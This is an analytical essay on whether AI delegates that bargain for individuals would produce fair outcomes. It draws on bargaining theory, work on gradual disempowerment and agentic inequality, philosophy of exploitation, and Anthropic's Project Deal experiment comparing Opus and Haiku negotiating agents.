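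A commenter on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that individuals' delegates could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't have all the coordination power. But the commenter assumes that the delegates share values. Ten thousand households may all want clean air and still disagree about who should pay for it. Better communication would help them find each other and draft a contract, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to let others pay.

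Another commenter accepts Kulveit's criticism of a free-for-all and proposes a system run by the government. Every citizen would get an equally powerful AI, customisable to their values, and the AIs would debate under fixed rules, like a legislature with a member for every citizen. Otherwise, the commenter thinks, the rich would buy smarter and more numerous AIs, and reckless people would gain by supervising theirs less. A third commenter doubts that equal intelligence would be enough, even if companies had no delegates. Some ways of making money work better with more capital, so the richest people's advisers could still outperform everyone else's.

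Kulveit says that personal delegates would help at the margin and that people would be worse off if only companies and states had delegates. But Kulveit claims that individuals also need something like a state whose aim is to empower its citizens.

### When labour stops being leverage

Even if delegates were equally capable and well coordinated, their principals' positions could worsen from one agreement to the next. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, workers and unions lose leverage, and even voting and consumer choice may give people less control. Kulveit and colleagues don't think that aligning each AI with its user would be enough to prevent this, but they do recommend AI delegates as one of several remedies.

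The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, makes a similar argument about the social contract. Leaders can't have an economy or an army without people, and companies have to pay well for talent they can't replace. AI could remove that dependence, much as oil revenue can let a government neglect its citizens. In one of the series' historical examples, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. When iron later let states arm a significant part of the population, power spread and economic inequality fell. The essays present such incentives as a strong influence on societies over the long run, not as a certainty.

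In the bargaining model, a side loses leverage when its disagreement point, meaning what it would have if talks failed, gets worse. For example, a firm and its workers might produce 100 together. If talks failed, the firm would have 20, and the workers would also have 20 because they could find other work during the dispute. Agreement creates a surplus of 60, and splitting it equally gives each side 50 in total. If AI takes over that other work, the workers' fallback drops to zero. The surplus rises to 80, and an equal split gives the firm 60 in total and the workers 40. If AI can also do some of the workers' jobs inside the firm, the firm's own fallback improves.

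| Change | Firm without a deal | Workers without a deal | Firm's share | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Workers' other jobs disappear | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| AI can do much of the firm's work | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| AI can do nearly all of it | 90 | 0 | 95 | 5 |

When the workers lose their other job options, they gain 40 from a deal instead of 30, even though they take home 10 less. A delegate that measured its success by the gain over no agreement would seem to do better as its principal grew weaker.

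Losing the 20 affects the workers' bargain only if they could have earned that money while talks were deadlocked, for instance from casual work during a strike. Losing the option of a permanent job elsewhere worth 20 would change nothing, because the bargain already gave them 50. The firm's improved fallback is harder to dismiss, because a plant that AI can run during a strike earns money while talks are deadlocked.

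Bargaining alone would not keep workers' share falling. Suppose employers and workers split the gains 60/40, and each side's only fallback in the next dispute is savings worth 40 per cent of its last share. The disagreement payoffs would be 24 and 16, so with equal bargaining weights the next split would be 54/46. Later splits would move closer to equality unless something else kept widening the gap. The critics' prediction therefore depends on AI continuing to replace labour faster than workers find other sources of leverage.

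The workers could end up with less even if output grew. If the joint output rose to 1,000 but the firm could produce 980 without them, the surplus would be 20 and their share would be 10, down from 50. A loyal delegate could still look for a better offer, as a tenant's delegate does by approaching several landlords, but that helps much less if every employer can buy the same AI.

### Whether advisers would warn people in time

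One reply to the critics is that loyal AIs could also advise their principals. Before approving a new way of running a company or a government, people could ask their AIs whether it would leave them without power. If the answer was yes, those who still held power would have a selfish reason to refuse. One commenter on Kulveit's post similarly asks why companies would end up doing things that were catastrophic for their own shareholders.

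*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI. In the most extreme case, where every human loses power, everyone would have a very strong incentive to fix the problem.

This is a good reply to the fear that nobody will notice until all humans have lost control, but it does less for people with little bargaining power. A shareholder who gets a warning can vote against the plan, but a worker who learns that next year's contract will be worse still has a disagreement payoff of zero. If a few people keep their power while most lose theirs, those few don't share the incentive to change course, and their loyal advisers may tell them, correctly, that the arrangement serves them well. Competition could also make advice hard to follow, because an organisation that waits for people to think through each decision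 may lose to one that lets its AI decide.

The Intelligence Curse predicts that AI will replace labour before it makes coordination much easier, so help from delegates could come after many people have lost the leverage they need to bargain. Kulveit's remedy faces the same difficulty, because citizens would have to secure a state that protects them while governments still depend on their work and taxes.

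## The case that fairness depends on starting rules and access

Krier expects good delegates to cost almost nothing, while Kulveit expects companies to have far better ones than individuals. Much of their disagreement is therefore about who will have good delegates. On a third view, whether bargaining through delegates is fair depends on who has agents, how good the agents are and what each party starts with. This view is easy to accept because it yields no predictions until those details are specified. Several groups of researchers have tried to specify them.

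### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides unequal access to agents into differences in availability, quality and quantity. Availability depends on whether a company sells an agent in someone's country, whether that person can afford it, and whether it works well in their language. Access to a chatbot isn't enough, because a working agent also needs software that lets it plan and act.

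An agent's quality includes its intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most for inequality, since an agent without tools can only give advice. An aggressive disposition might help an agent negotiate but make it terrible at customer service.

The number of agents matters because many agents can work on a task in parallel. Several ordinary agents may even outperform one better agent, especially if they differ from one another. Near-identical agents add less because their work overlaps. This weakens Kulveit's worry about companies running more copies, but only when the copies work on the same problem, not when a firm assigns one copy to each of 10,000 customers.

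| Gap | What could narrow it | What could widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Cheap basic agents; instructions in ordinary language | Missing infrastructure; export controls on AI chips |
| Quality | Falling running costs; tasks for which a basic agent is good enough | Premium tiers; firms' private data; platforms that restrict access to tools |
| Quantity | Diminishing returns from similar agents | High prices for running many agents at once |

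Earlier digital divides were mostly about tools such as phones and spreadsheets. Sharp and colleagues think delegates are different because having many agents is more like managing a workforce than owning a better tool, and because those agents compete directly with other people's agents.

That competition complicates one of the remedies they discuss, universal basic agency. Under this proposal, access to an agent is what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims. Everyone would be entitled to an agent of sufficient quality, even if others had stronger or more numerous ones. Such a minimum would work well for claiming a benefit or filling in a form, where nobody is on the other side. In a negotiation, what counts as sufficient depends on the opponent's agents, so the minimum would have to rise whenever the best agents improved. Krier's public agents and vouchers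 have the same problem.

Equal agents would also leave the parties' starting positions unequal. In the earlier example of dividing 100, one side had 40 without a deal. The other side's delegate would have to win 50 of the surplus of 60 for better representation alone to produce an even split. That is a lot to expect of a delegate, so anyone who wants equal results probably has to change the starting positions as well.

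### An auction with equal budgets

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose giving every user the same starting amount of a virtual currency in special markets for AI agents. Users' delegates would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets, specialised tools and priority in a queue. The auction would not sell the agents themselves, and people's ordinary wealth would stay as unequal as before.

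The proposal draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked in 1981 what it would mean for a society to devote an equal share of resources to each person's life. Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin's Auction* (2023) describe his thought experiment, in which people start again on a desert island where nobody owns anything. Identical bundles would suit few of them because their tastes differ. Making everyone equally satisfied would give more to people with expensive tastes and leave less for everyone else. Dworkin instead gives them equal means to bid and auctions everything on the island, so the price of each thing reflects how much other people want it.

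The resulting shares are equal if they pass the envy test, which means nobody would swap their bundle for anyone else's. *Editors' Note*, an introduction to a later essay on Dworkin, traces the idea to the economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have 100 credits each, and their delegates bid for 100 hours of computing and 100 sessions with a medical dataset. Ana and Ben want only computing, and Chloe wants only the data. Ana and Ben spend 200 credits between them, so an hour costs 2 credits and each gets 50 hours. Chloe is the only bidder for the data, so she gets all 100 sessions for 1 credit each. Nobody would rather have someone else's share, and everyone does better than they would with a third of each resource. If Ana had 300 credits instead, an hour would cost 4 credits, and she would get 75 hours and Ben would get 25. Ben would rather have Ana's share, so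 the result would fail the test.

However, the test does not detect differences between the agents. If budgets are equal again but Ana's delegate gets twice as much done in an hour as Ben's, each still buys 50 hours. Ben has no reason to prefer her 50 to his own, so the auction passes even though Ana gets twice as much done. Tomašev and colleagues hope that equal budgets would reduce the advantage of having a better agent, but they concede that better agents may bid more cleverly and make better use of what they win.

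Dworkin faced a similar problem with human talent. He kept people's labour out of the auction, partly because others would bid so much for a talented person's time that the person would have to work constantly to buy any of it back. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes this and argues that the exclusion leaves an inequality between the talented and the untalented that egalitarians can't justify. Whoever is right about people, Dworkin's reason is much weaker for software, because an auction could include access to the best agents without taking away anybody's free time. Auctioning computing power already achieves part of this, because an agent often performs better with more of it.

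Equal budgets also don't account for unequal needs. If delegates used their credits to bid for clean air, a resident with severe asthma would have to spend more of them than a healthy neighbor. Dworkin's answer is hypothetical insurance. People imagine that they don't know whether they have a condition and decide how much cover they would buy. The government then collects the average premium through taxes and gives the payout to everyone who has the condition. The Pomona College notes object that nobody actually chose the policy and that the average payout might not meet a disabled person's needs.

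A real version would need to stop people from claiming more than one budget. Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a unique human being, for example through an iris scan or confirmation by people the system has already verified. It would also need a rule about exchanging credits for money. If users can sell their credits, rich users can buy them, and the equal start may soon disappear. A ban on sales would protect equal bidding power, but a poor user might reasonably prefer to sell credits to pay the rent. Tomašev and colleagues want regulators to control the exchange, and they accept that people without agents would need some other way to be heard.

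### Platforms and matched agents

Existing markets are hardly a fair baseline. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that online platforms already have great power over their users and that agents could reduce it. An agent could compare prices across services, challenge an unfair charge or find other customers with the same complaint. It could also make it easier to switch services. Easier switching strengthens a user's bargaining position by improving their alternatives to the platform. Pattison and colleagues accept that inequality between agents is a real concern, but leave open whether it is worse than the inequalities people live with now.

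Platforms can prevent much of this by blocking agents. Pattison and colleagues therefore propose that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, that agents and platforms should be open about what they are doing, and that platforms should restrict agents only as far as a concrete risk requires.

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows how much depends on such rules. A federal judge had barred Perplexity's agent from shopping on Amazon for its users, but an appeals court lifted the order on August 4, 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court held Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under two anti-hacking laws, because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The court refused a rehearing in September, and the underlying case continues, according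 to *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026). The ruling weakened Amazon's position if it and Perplexity fail to agree on terms, even though it made no agent more capable. Platforms can still keep agents out by other means, including technical barriers and their terms of service.

Access does not guarantee that power moves to users, either. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) points out that platforms own the goods and services an agent needs to reach, and warns that the agent could itself become "the next gatekeeper".

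One remedy for unequal ability among agents is to match each agent with others at its level. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, propose credentials that would record what an agent can do, which tools it has and, probably under a pseudonym, who is responsible for it. Digital clearinghouses would check the credentials and handle the transactions. A user could then tell an agent to deal only with agents of the same capability level, which Kapoor and colleagues think might reduce the pressure to keep buying stronger agents. Pattison and colleagues list this among the possible remedies but don't expect an easy solution.

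The remedy requires the weaker side to be willing to walk away. A tenant whose delegate refuses to talk to a landlord's stronger one may lose the flat. If most tenants refused, the landlord would have to use a weaker delegate, but each tenant would be tempted to make an exception for a flat they really wanted. A law requiring both sides to use equally capable delegates would remove that temptation. Even then, certifying a delegate would not show whether a stronger model had planned its strategy beforehand.

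Certifying ability is also harder than certifying identity. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that ties each of an agent's actions to a credential and to the person who authorised it, which helps establish who is responsible for a bad deal. A capability credential would also need a trusted test of negotiating skill that keeps up with new models.

### Who sets the rules?

The main objection to the third view is that if unequal parties settle the starting rules and endowments through political bargaining, the rules will favour whoever was already strong. Somebody has to impose equal budgets, access rights or matched agents, and the people who would lose from them can resist. Sharp and colleagues see a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

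The bargaining model supports the objection. Suppose the existing rules give a strong party 80 and a weak party 20, while new rules would raise the total to 110 and give each party 55. The strong party can refuse and keep its 80, so the old rules are the disagreement point for a bargain about new ones. Agreement would create a surplus of 10, and splitting it equally would leave the strong party with 85 and the weak party with 25. The parties might well adopt the new rules, but the weak party would have to give the strong party 30 of its 55 in exchange.

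Defenders of the third view can reply that a society can put its basic rules to a vote in which everyone counts equally, rather than bargain over them like an ordinary deal. If more people expect to get 20 than 80, a majority will choose the new rules, and nobody has to compensate the strong party for its consent. This works only if a majority is enough, because requiring unanimity would give the strong party its veto back, which was Barry's complaint about unanimity rules.

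People could also choose rules before they know how the rules will affect them, as Rawls wanted. With an even chance of being the strong or the weak party, a person could expect 50 on average under the old rules and a guaranteed 55 under the new ones, so even someone selfish would choose the new rules. Nautilus' *Math Shall Set You Free* gives the familiar small-scale example of one person cutting a cake and the other choosing a piece. The cutter has a reason to make the pieces equal because she doesn't know which one she will get.

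She loses that reason if she knows what the chooser likes. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, the cutter likes both equally, and the chooser cares only about chocolate. The cutter can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser takes the first piece, which leaves the cutter with nearly three quarters of the cake. Neither would swap, so even this division passes the envy test.

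People who choose rules for AI delegates may know their own prospects in much the same way. In the example with 80 and 20, anyone who estimates their chance of being the strong party at more than about 58 per cent would expect to do better on average under the old rules. A large technology company's chance is probably already well above that, and AI advisers that forecast well would help others estimate theirs.

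Fair rules are easier to agree on before people know who will win, which is a reason to choose them early. Sharp and colleagues describe a familiar dilemma about regulating technology, in which early rules are hard to design because little is known, and late rules are hard to impose because the technology has become entrenched. The usual statement of the dilemma leaves out that waiting for better evidence can also make it harder to agree on fair rules. Pattison and colleagues similarly want a public debate about agents' access to the web before private companies settle the matter.

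Sharp and colleagues suggest using citizens' assemblies and deliberative polling to find out which gaps in agents' capabilities the public would accept. An assembly usually consists of people drawn by lot, and a deliberative poll asks people for their views after they have studied and discussed a question. People can't buy a place in either, but a legislature would normally still have to act on the results.

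Someone must also choose the procedure, so the objection always has some force. It is weakest in countries that already have equal votes and courts that can enforce the outcome, because reformers there don't have to win these first. It is much stronger for agreements between states, which have no common electorate and can usually refuse to be bound by rules they dislike.

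## Whether a deal that benefits both sides can still be unjust

In all the bargains described so far, each party does at least as well as it would have without a deal. Luke gets fewer evenings than Matthew, but he still does better than if they played over each other. If everyone agrees and everyone gains, it is hard to see who has a complaint. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such deals can still be unjust, mostly when discussing sweatshops and price gouging (charging very high prices in an emergency).

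In a standard example, a swimmer is drowning and the only person with a boat demands $100,000 for a rescue. The swimmer accepts. Both gain, yet most people think the boat owner has done something wrong. This is mutually advantageous exploitation, a voluntary deal that leaves both sides better off but in which one side takes unfair advantage of the other. Taking advantage of someone is not always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a chess player who exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence.

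The unfairness can't simply be an unequal split of the gains. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the sale creates a surplus of about $1 million, and 99.9 per cent of it goes to the hiker. If fairness required equal gains, the hiker would be exploiting the seller. Nash's solution would also favour a higher price. It would have two equally skilled bargainers settle on about $500,000, if the hiker could pay up to $1 million and valued money in proportion to its amount. Anyone who thinks $1,000 is too much must be using some other standard.

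### The nonworseness claim

The best-known defence of such deals is the nonworseness claim, which the philosopher Alan Wertheimer set out in 1996. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, gives three conditions for it: both sides benefit, both act voluntarily, and nobody else suffers. When a deal meets all three, exploiting someone can't be morally worse than having nothing to do with them. A full argument for permitting the deal looks like this:

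1. A is free not to deal with B at all.
2. A's offer meets the three conditions.
3. A deal that meets them can't be morally worse than no deal (the nonworseness claim).
4. If one option is no worse than another that A is free to choose, A is free to choose it too.
5. So A may make the deal, even if its terms are unfair.

The nonworseness claim does not establish the argument's conclusion by itself. Ferguson (2013) points out in *The Paradox of Exploitation* that one wrong act can be better than another, so a person could agree that an unfair deal is better than no deal and still condemn it. The conclusion also needs steps 1 and 4, and critics have attacked both.

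The drowning swimmer is a poor test of the argument because step 1 is false there. Most people think the boat owner has a duty to attempt a rescue. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski focuses on cases where the duty is much less obvious, such as a trader who sells generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. We don't usually blame people who own generators and stay at home. The trader does more for the victims than they do, so it seems odd to blame only the trader.

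In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) argues that laws against price gouging are unjustified, that gouging is not generally wrong, and that it need not reflect badly on the seller's character. Zwolinski (2009) concedes that the nonworseness claim does not show price gougers to be virtuous. He adds that critics must name a better way to distribute scarce goods, and argues that market prices are more just than the alternatives proposed by the philosopher Jeremy Snyder. In later work, however, he holds that a deal that benefits both sides can still be wrongful exploitation, as when a rescuer demands a stranded person's entire net worth.

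If gouging disaster victims is no worse than ignoring them, as the nonworseness claim implies, and gouging them is seriously wrong, then ignoring them must be seriously wrong too. The claim itself gives no reason to prefer Zwolinski's conclusion to this less comfortable one.

### Horton and Muñoz on the right to walk away

Horton (2019) accepts the less comfortable conclusion, at least in some cases, in *The Exploitation Problem*. In his example, which Muñoz sets out in detail in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his eyesight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day without a break. It seems wrong to make this offer. But it also seems permissible to keep your $1,000, and it is hard to believe that you should let Bob go blind rather than make him an offer he would gladly accept.

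Horton argues that keeping the money is also wrong. Suppose Bob's 1,600 hours of work are worth $5,000 to you, far more than the $1,000. You could then ask for only 320 hours, or 40 ordinary working days, and break even, and Bob would still keep his sight. Horton holds that it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm when you can do so without loss to anyone and without breaking any other moral rule. Exploiting Bob and ignoring him are therefore both wrong, and ignoring him is worse.

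This view is demanding. The break-even deal gives Bob the whole surplus and leaves you at your disagreement point. A firm that follows the rule strictly could make little or no profit from people in serious trouble, and it could not avoid the obligation by staying away from them.

Muñoz objects that a break-even deal may not exist. He writes that many foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and have to leave the country if they quit and can't find a new employer within two weeks. He thinks this is clearly exploitative. But the government can't easily work out which kinder policy would leave it no worse off, and might be unable to pass it anyway.

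Muñoz rejects step 4 instead. Suppose a building is about to collapse on two children, and you would lose both arms whether you saved one child or both. You are free to save neither, because the sacrifice is so great. But if you do make the sacrifice, saving only one child is wrong, even though it is no worse than saving none. Your right not to help does not include a right to save fewer children for the same sacrifice. Muñoz argues that, in the same way, a right not to deal with Bob does not include a right to exploit him.

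The example refutes step 4 as a general rule, because it shows that a wrong act can be no worse than a permissible one. It less clearly applies to exploitation, because saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice, while giving Bob better terms would reduce your profit. Muñoz admits this gap and says closing it would take a deeper account of what is wrong with exploitation.

### Ferguson on consent

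Ferguson has since moved closer to Zwolinski's view, with a different argument. *Exploitation's grounding problem* (Ferguson 2024) accepts that unfair terms are wrong, other things being equal, but argues that valid consent removes the wrong. If you own a smartwatch with a fair price of $75, you may sell it to a neighbour for $75 or give it away, so it would be strange if you could not also agree to sell it for $20. The same should hold for your labour.

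Ferguson challenges the idea that workers' interests give them a right to fair terms that they can't give up. An unfair deal serves a worker's interests better than no deal. If the loss from unfair terms is serious enough to give the worker a right to fair ones, then the larger loss from getting no job should give the worker a right to be hired, but few people believe that employers must hire everyone who would benefit.

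Agreement is not always valid consent. Ferguson lists three things that can invalidate it:

- fraud;
- pressure that stops a person from thinking properly;
- coercion, which he defines as a threat to do something impermissible.

The boat owner coerces the swimmer by threatening to withhold a rescue that the swimmer is owed. An invading army coerces a government in much the same way when the government signs a treaty to stop the invasion. An employer who threatens not to hire anyone isn't coercing people unless the employer had a duty to hire. Ferguson concludes that in many well-known cases of exploitation, probably including some sweatshops, the worker's consent is valid and the employer does not wrong the worker. But the worker's consent can't excuse harm to other people.

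A good AI delegate would read the whole contract and not panic under a deadline, so it could remove much of the fraud and pressure. On Ferguson's view, this would make more unfair deals permissible, even where the terms did not improve.

The comparison with the watch is weaker than it looks because the watch's owner could have sold it to a stranger for $75 and chose to accept less, while a worker with one possible employer never had the chance to take a fair wage. For Ferguson, the missing option matters only if the employer had a duty to provide it, so the argument depends on what the stronger side owed the weaker one before negotiations began.

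### Four accounts of unfair terms

Zwolinski, Horton and Ferguson mostly leave open which terms are unfair. If a worker's labour is worth $10 an hour to the only employer around, and the worker could barely survive on $2, a wage of $3 gives the employer $7 of the $8 surplus. Philosophers disagree about what would make this wage exploitative.

| Account | The $3 wage is exploitative if | It is not exploitative if |
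|---|---|---|
| Unfair price (Wertheimer) | A competitive market would pay more | $3 would still be the going rate |
| Unmet need (Snyder) | The worker can't meet basic needs on it | It covers those needs, whatever the employer earns |
| Domination (Nicholas Vrousalis) | The employer uses power over the worker to get rich | The employer has no such power |
| Past injustice (Hillel Steiner) | The wage is low because someone wrongly shut the worker out of other jobs | The worker's skills are simply not worth much |

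Wertheimer's standard is the price in an imaginary competitive market where neither side can use the other's ignorance or special weakness. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in a town close to famine, provided the buyers could afford it, because that was the market price there. But it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100. The standard works less well for poverty, because even a competitive wage can be miserable when thousands of people are desperate for work. Wertheimer accepts that a fair market price "may or may not be a 'just price'".

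Snyder's account addresses that problem directly, but it gives odd results in other cases. Two very poor people who trade with each other can't meet each other's needs, yet neither seems to be exploiting the other. A rich person can buy another rich person's yacht at an unfairly low price even though both have everything they need. Snyder's standard is also unclear about how much someone should pay a poor stallholder for one apple. The price surely doesn't have to cover the seller's food for a year, and whether it should cover a day's food depends on how many apples the stall sells.

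For Vrousalis, exploitation is a way of getting rich by making someone else serve you, and it need not involve unfairness. The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller also profits from power over hungry customers, and it is hard to see what the seller has done wrong unless the price is unfair.

Steiner's account explains why the source of a weakness can matter. If you forgot your lunch, you have no complaint about paying for a sandwich, but you might if someone stole your lunch. Zwolinski doubts that past injustice is either necessary or sufficient for exploitation. A hiker who got lost through poor planning has suffered no injustice, but a rescuer who demands everything the hiker owns still seems exploitative. And a builder who charges the normal price to replace a house destroyed by arson profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone.

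No account of exploitation covers every case, and the choice among them affects what to expect of AI delegates. A worker's delegate that finds other employers can do a lot to correct an unfair price in Wertheimer's sense. It can do much less about the worker's need if the work is worth little to every employer, and it can't undo an injustice that happened before the talks. If Steiner or Vrousalis is right, two equally good delegates can reach an exploitative deal without either making a mistake.

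### Better off than when?

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The definition is incomplete without a baseline to compare against. The hiker who buys water at $1,000 is better off than with no sale, but worse off than with a sale at a fair price.

How the parties got what they have also matters. Suppose two parties each have 50, and one steals 30 from the other, leaving the thief with 80 and the victim with 20. They then find a joint project worth 10 more. Splitting that gain evenly leaves them with 85 and 25, the same as in the earlier bargain over new rules, but here one side got its advantage by stealing.

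| | Thief | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 50 | 50 |
| After the theft, without a deal | 80 | 20 |
| After the deal | 85 | 25 |
| If the thief had returned the 30 first | 55 | 55 |

The deal is a Pareto improvement over what the two sides held the day before it, since each gains 5. But the thief is still 35 better off than on the day before the theft, and the victim is 25 worse off. Splitting the 10 evenly is fair only if it was fair for the thief to hold 80 and the victim 20 before the deal. Nash's formula would give the same split whether or not those holdings were fair.

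More deals would not repair the damage, even though each would be voluntary and benefit both sides. If the two parties kept finding projects worth 10 and splitting the gains equally, the victim would be back at 50 after six deals, but the thief would have 110, and the gap between them would still be 60.

Ferguson's 2013 account of exploitation fits this case closely. It requires that an uncorrected violation of property rights has left one party worse off if no deal is made, that this party therefore gets less from the bargain and the other gets more, and that the other party knows this. The other party need not have committed the violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tourist who has to sell her phone quickly because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. The phone might fetch $1,000 if she could wait, but the only buyer she can find would pay at most $200, and she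 would accept as little as $100. Nash's bargaining solution sets the price at $150, so the buyer gets a bargain because of a burglary someone else committed.

An obvious remedy is to bargain from a corrected baseline. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed something like this, with a starting point that excludes what the parties had gained by harming each other. This is easy to apply when the theft happened last week and everyone agrees on the amount, but much harder for land that has been changing hands for three centuries. Past wrongs lie behind so many present holdings that we may know a deal is unfair without knowing which side is getting too much.

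### Allowing a deal without calling it fair

Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, defends what he calls the "Reasonable View," that an employer can wrongfully exploit a worker who consents and benefits, and that outsiders may still have good reason not to stop it. Both can be true because the fairness of the terms depends on what the worker should have got, while the decision to block the deal depends on what the worker would get instead.

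Without the deal, the victim of the theft ends up with 20 instead of 25. A delegate that refused every unfair deal would leave its principal 5 worse off each time and recover nothing from the thief. The philosopher Allen Wood warns that banning exploitative deals can mean "consigning the vulnerable person to an even worse fate than being exploited".

Consent and mutual gain are therefore good reasons to permit a deal, but they aren't evidence that its terms are fair, and they don't rule out all regulation. If a law let the thief keep only 1 of the 10 from the joint project, the thief would still gain by agreeing, and the victim would get 29 instead of 25. Wertheimer makes the same point about a rescuer with no competitors, who may accept a lower price if the law forbids a higher one. In a competitive market, where sellers already charge little more than their costs, capping the price below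 its current level could end the sales.

Even the strictest rule about the terms can change only how the surplus is divided. If the law made the thief return the 30 as a condition of doing the project, the thief would refuse and keep the 80. The most the victim could end up with through the project is 30, which is still 20 less than before the theft. The victim can recover the rest only if someone changes the starting positions. Wood calls this redistribution, as opposed to interfering with the deal. An adequate safety net for sweatshop workers would be one example.

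The deal can also make that harder. Suppose the thief insists that the victim give up any legal claim to the 30. If the chance that a court would return the money is more than one in six, the claim is worth more than the 5 that the victim gains from the deal, and signing is a mistake. A competent delegate would include the claim in its principal's disagreement point. With a one-in-three chance of recovering the 30, the two sides could expect 70 and 30 without a deal, and splitting the surplus evenly would give them 75 and 35. The victim would get 10 more than in a deal that ignored the claim, even if the case never went to court.

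## Whether stronger delegates win better terms

A delegate that overlooked the theft victim's legal claim would have left its principal 10 worse off. Kulveit expects losses like this to fall mostly on people with cheap delegates, while Krier expects cheap delegates to be good enough. Bargaining theory can't settle this because it doesn't predict how much a more skilful delegate would win. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure this by having AI models bargain with one another.

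### Project Deal

The best-documented test is *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market that the AI company Anthropic held in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Each person got $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. Their answers became the delegate's instructions. The delegates then listed goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, on the office messaging system, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without checking with anyone. Afterwards, people met to exchange the goods.

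Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one version, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and the participants didn't learn which until they had filled in a survey. Random assignment matters because people who choose a better model might also have better things to sell.

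The delegates in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the two mixed markets, a person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant took part in only about five deals in the real market. For the same item, a seller represented by Opus earned an estimated $2.68 more than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

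Some individual differences were much larger. An Opus delegate asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku delegate asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when represented by Haiku and $65 when represented by Opus.

Anthropic's two estimates can be applied to an item that would sell for $12 between two Opus delegates, on the assumption that the effects simply add up:

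| Seller's delegate | Buyer's delegate | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $12.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $14.45 |
| Haiku | Opus | $9.32 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $11.77 |

Two people represented by Haiku would trade at almost the same price as two people represented by Opus. A weak delegate costs its principal money mainly when the other side has a stronger one. If Opus cost $1 more per item than Haiku, each side would still gain by upgrading, whatever the other did. But if both upgraded, they would spend a combined $2 more per item and the price would change by 23 cents.

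That calculation leaves out the extra deals, which may have benefited everyone or come at the expense of people represented by Haiku. The totals are weak evidence about which happened. The real market, where every delegate was Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three markets, two of them mixed, averaged 199. Haiku delegates don't seem to have reduced trade much, so Opus may have won some deals that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

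Anthropic also cautions that the completed deals were not a random sample. If Opus was better at finding promising trades, the price estimates may overstate its advantage in haggling. This matters little to a principal selling an item, who benefits from a higher price whether the agent found a keener buyer or bargained harder with the first one.

A difference of $2.45 can also be a bigger share of the surplus than of the price. Suppose the seller of a $12 item would accept as little as $8 and the buyer would pay as much as $16. At $12, they split the $8 surplus equally. At $14.45, the seller gets 81 per cent of it. If their limits were $2 and $22, the same price would give the seller only 62 per cent. The experiment's price effects therefore can't be converted into a single bargaining weight.

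If a weight of 0.81 did apply to the earlier example of dividing 100, where one side has 40 without a deal, that side would get about 89 if it had the better delegate, 70 if the delegates were equal, and about 51 if the other side had the better one. A skill gap of that size could nearly cancel an unequal start, but only if the poorer side had the better delegate, which is unlikely while better delegates cost more.

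### A loss that few people noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. People were about 0.2 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, but chance could easily explain the difference. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher.

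The survey is weaker evidence than it seems that people can't tell the difference. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Average fairness ratings can also hide large differences between deals, since a deal rated 1 and a deal rated 7 average to 4.

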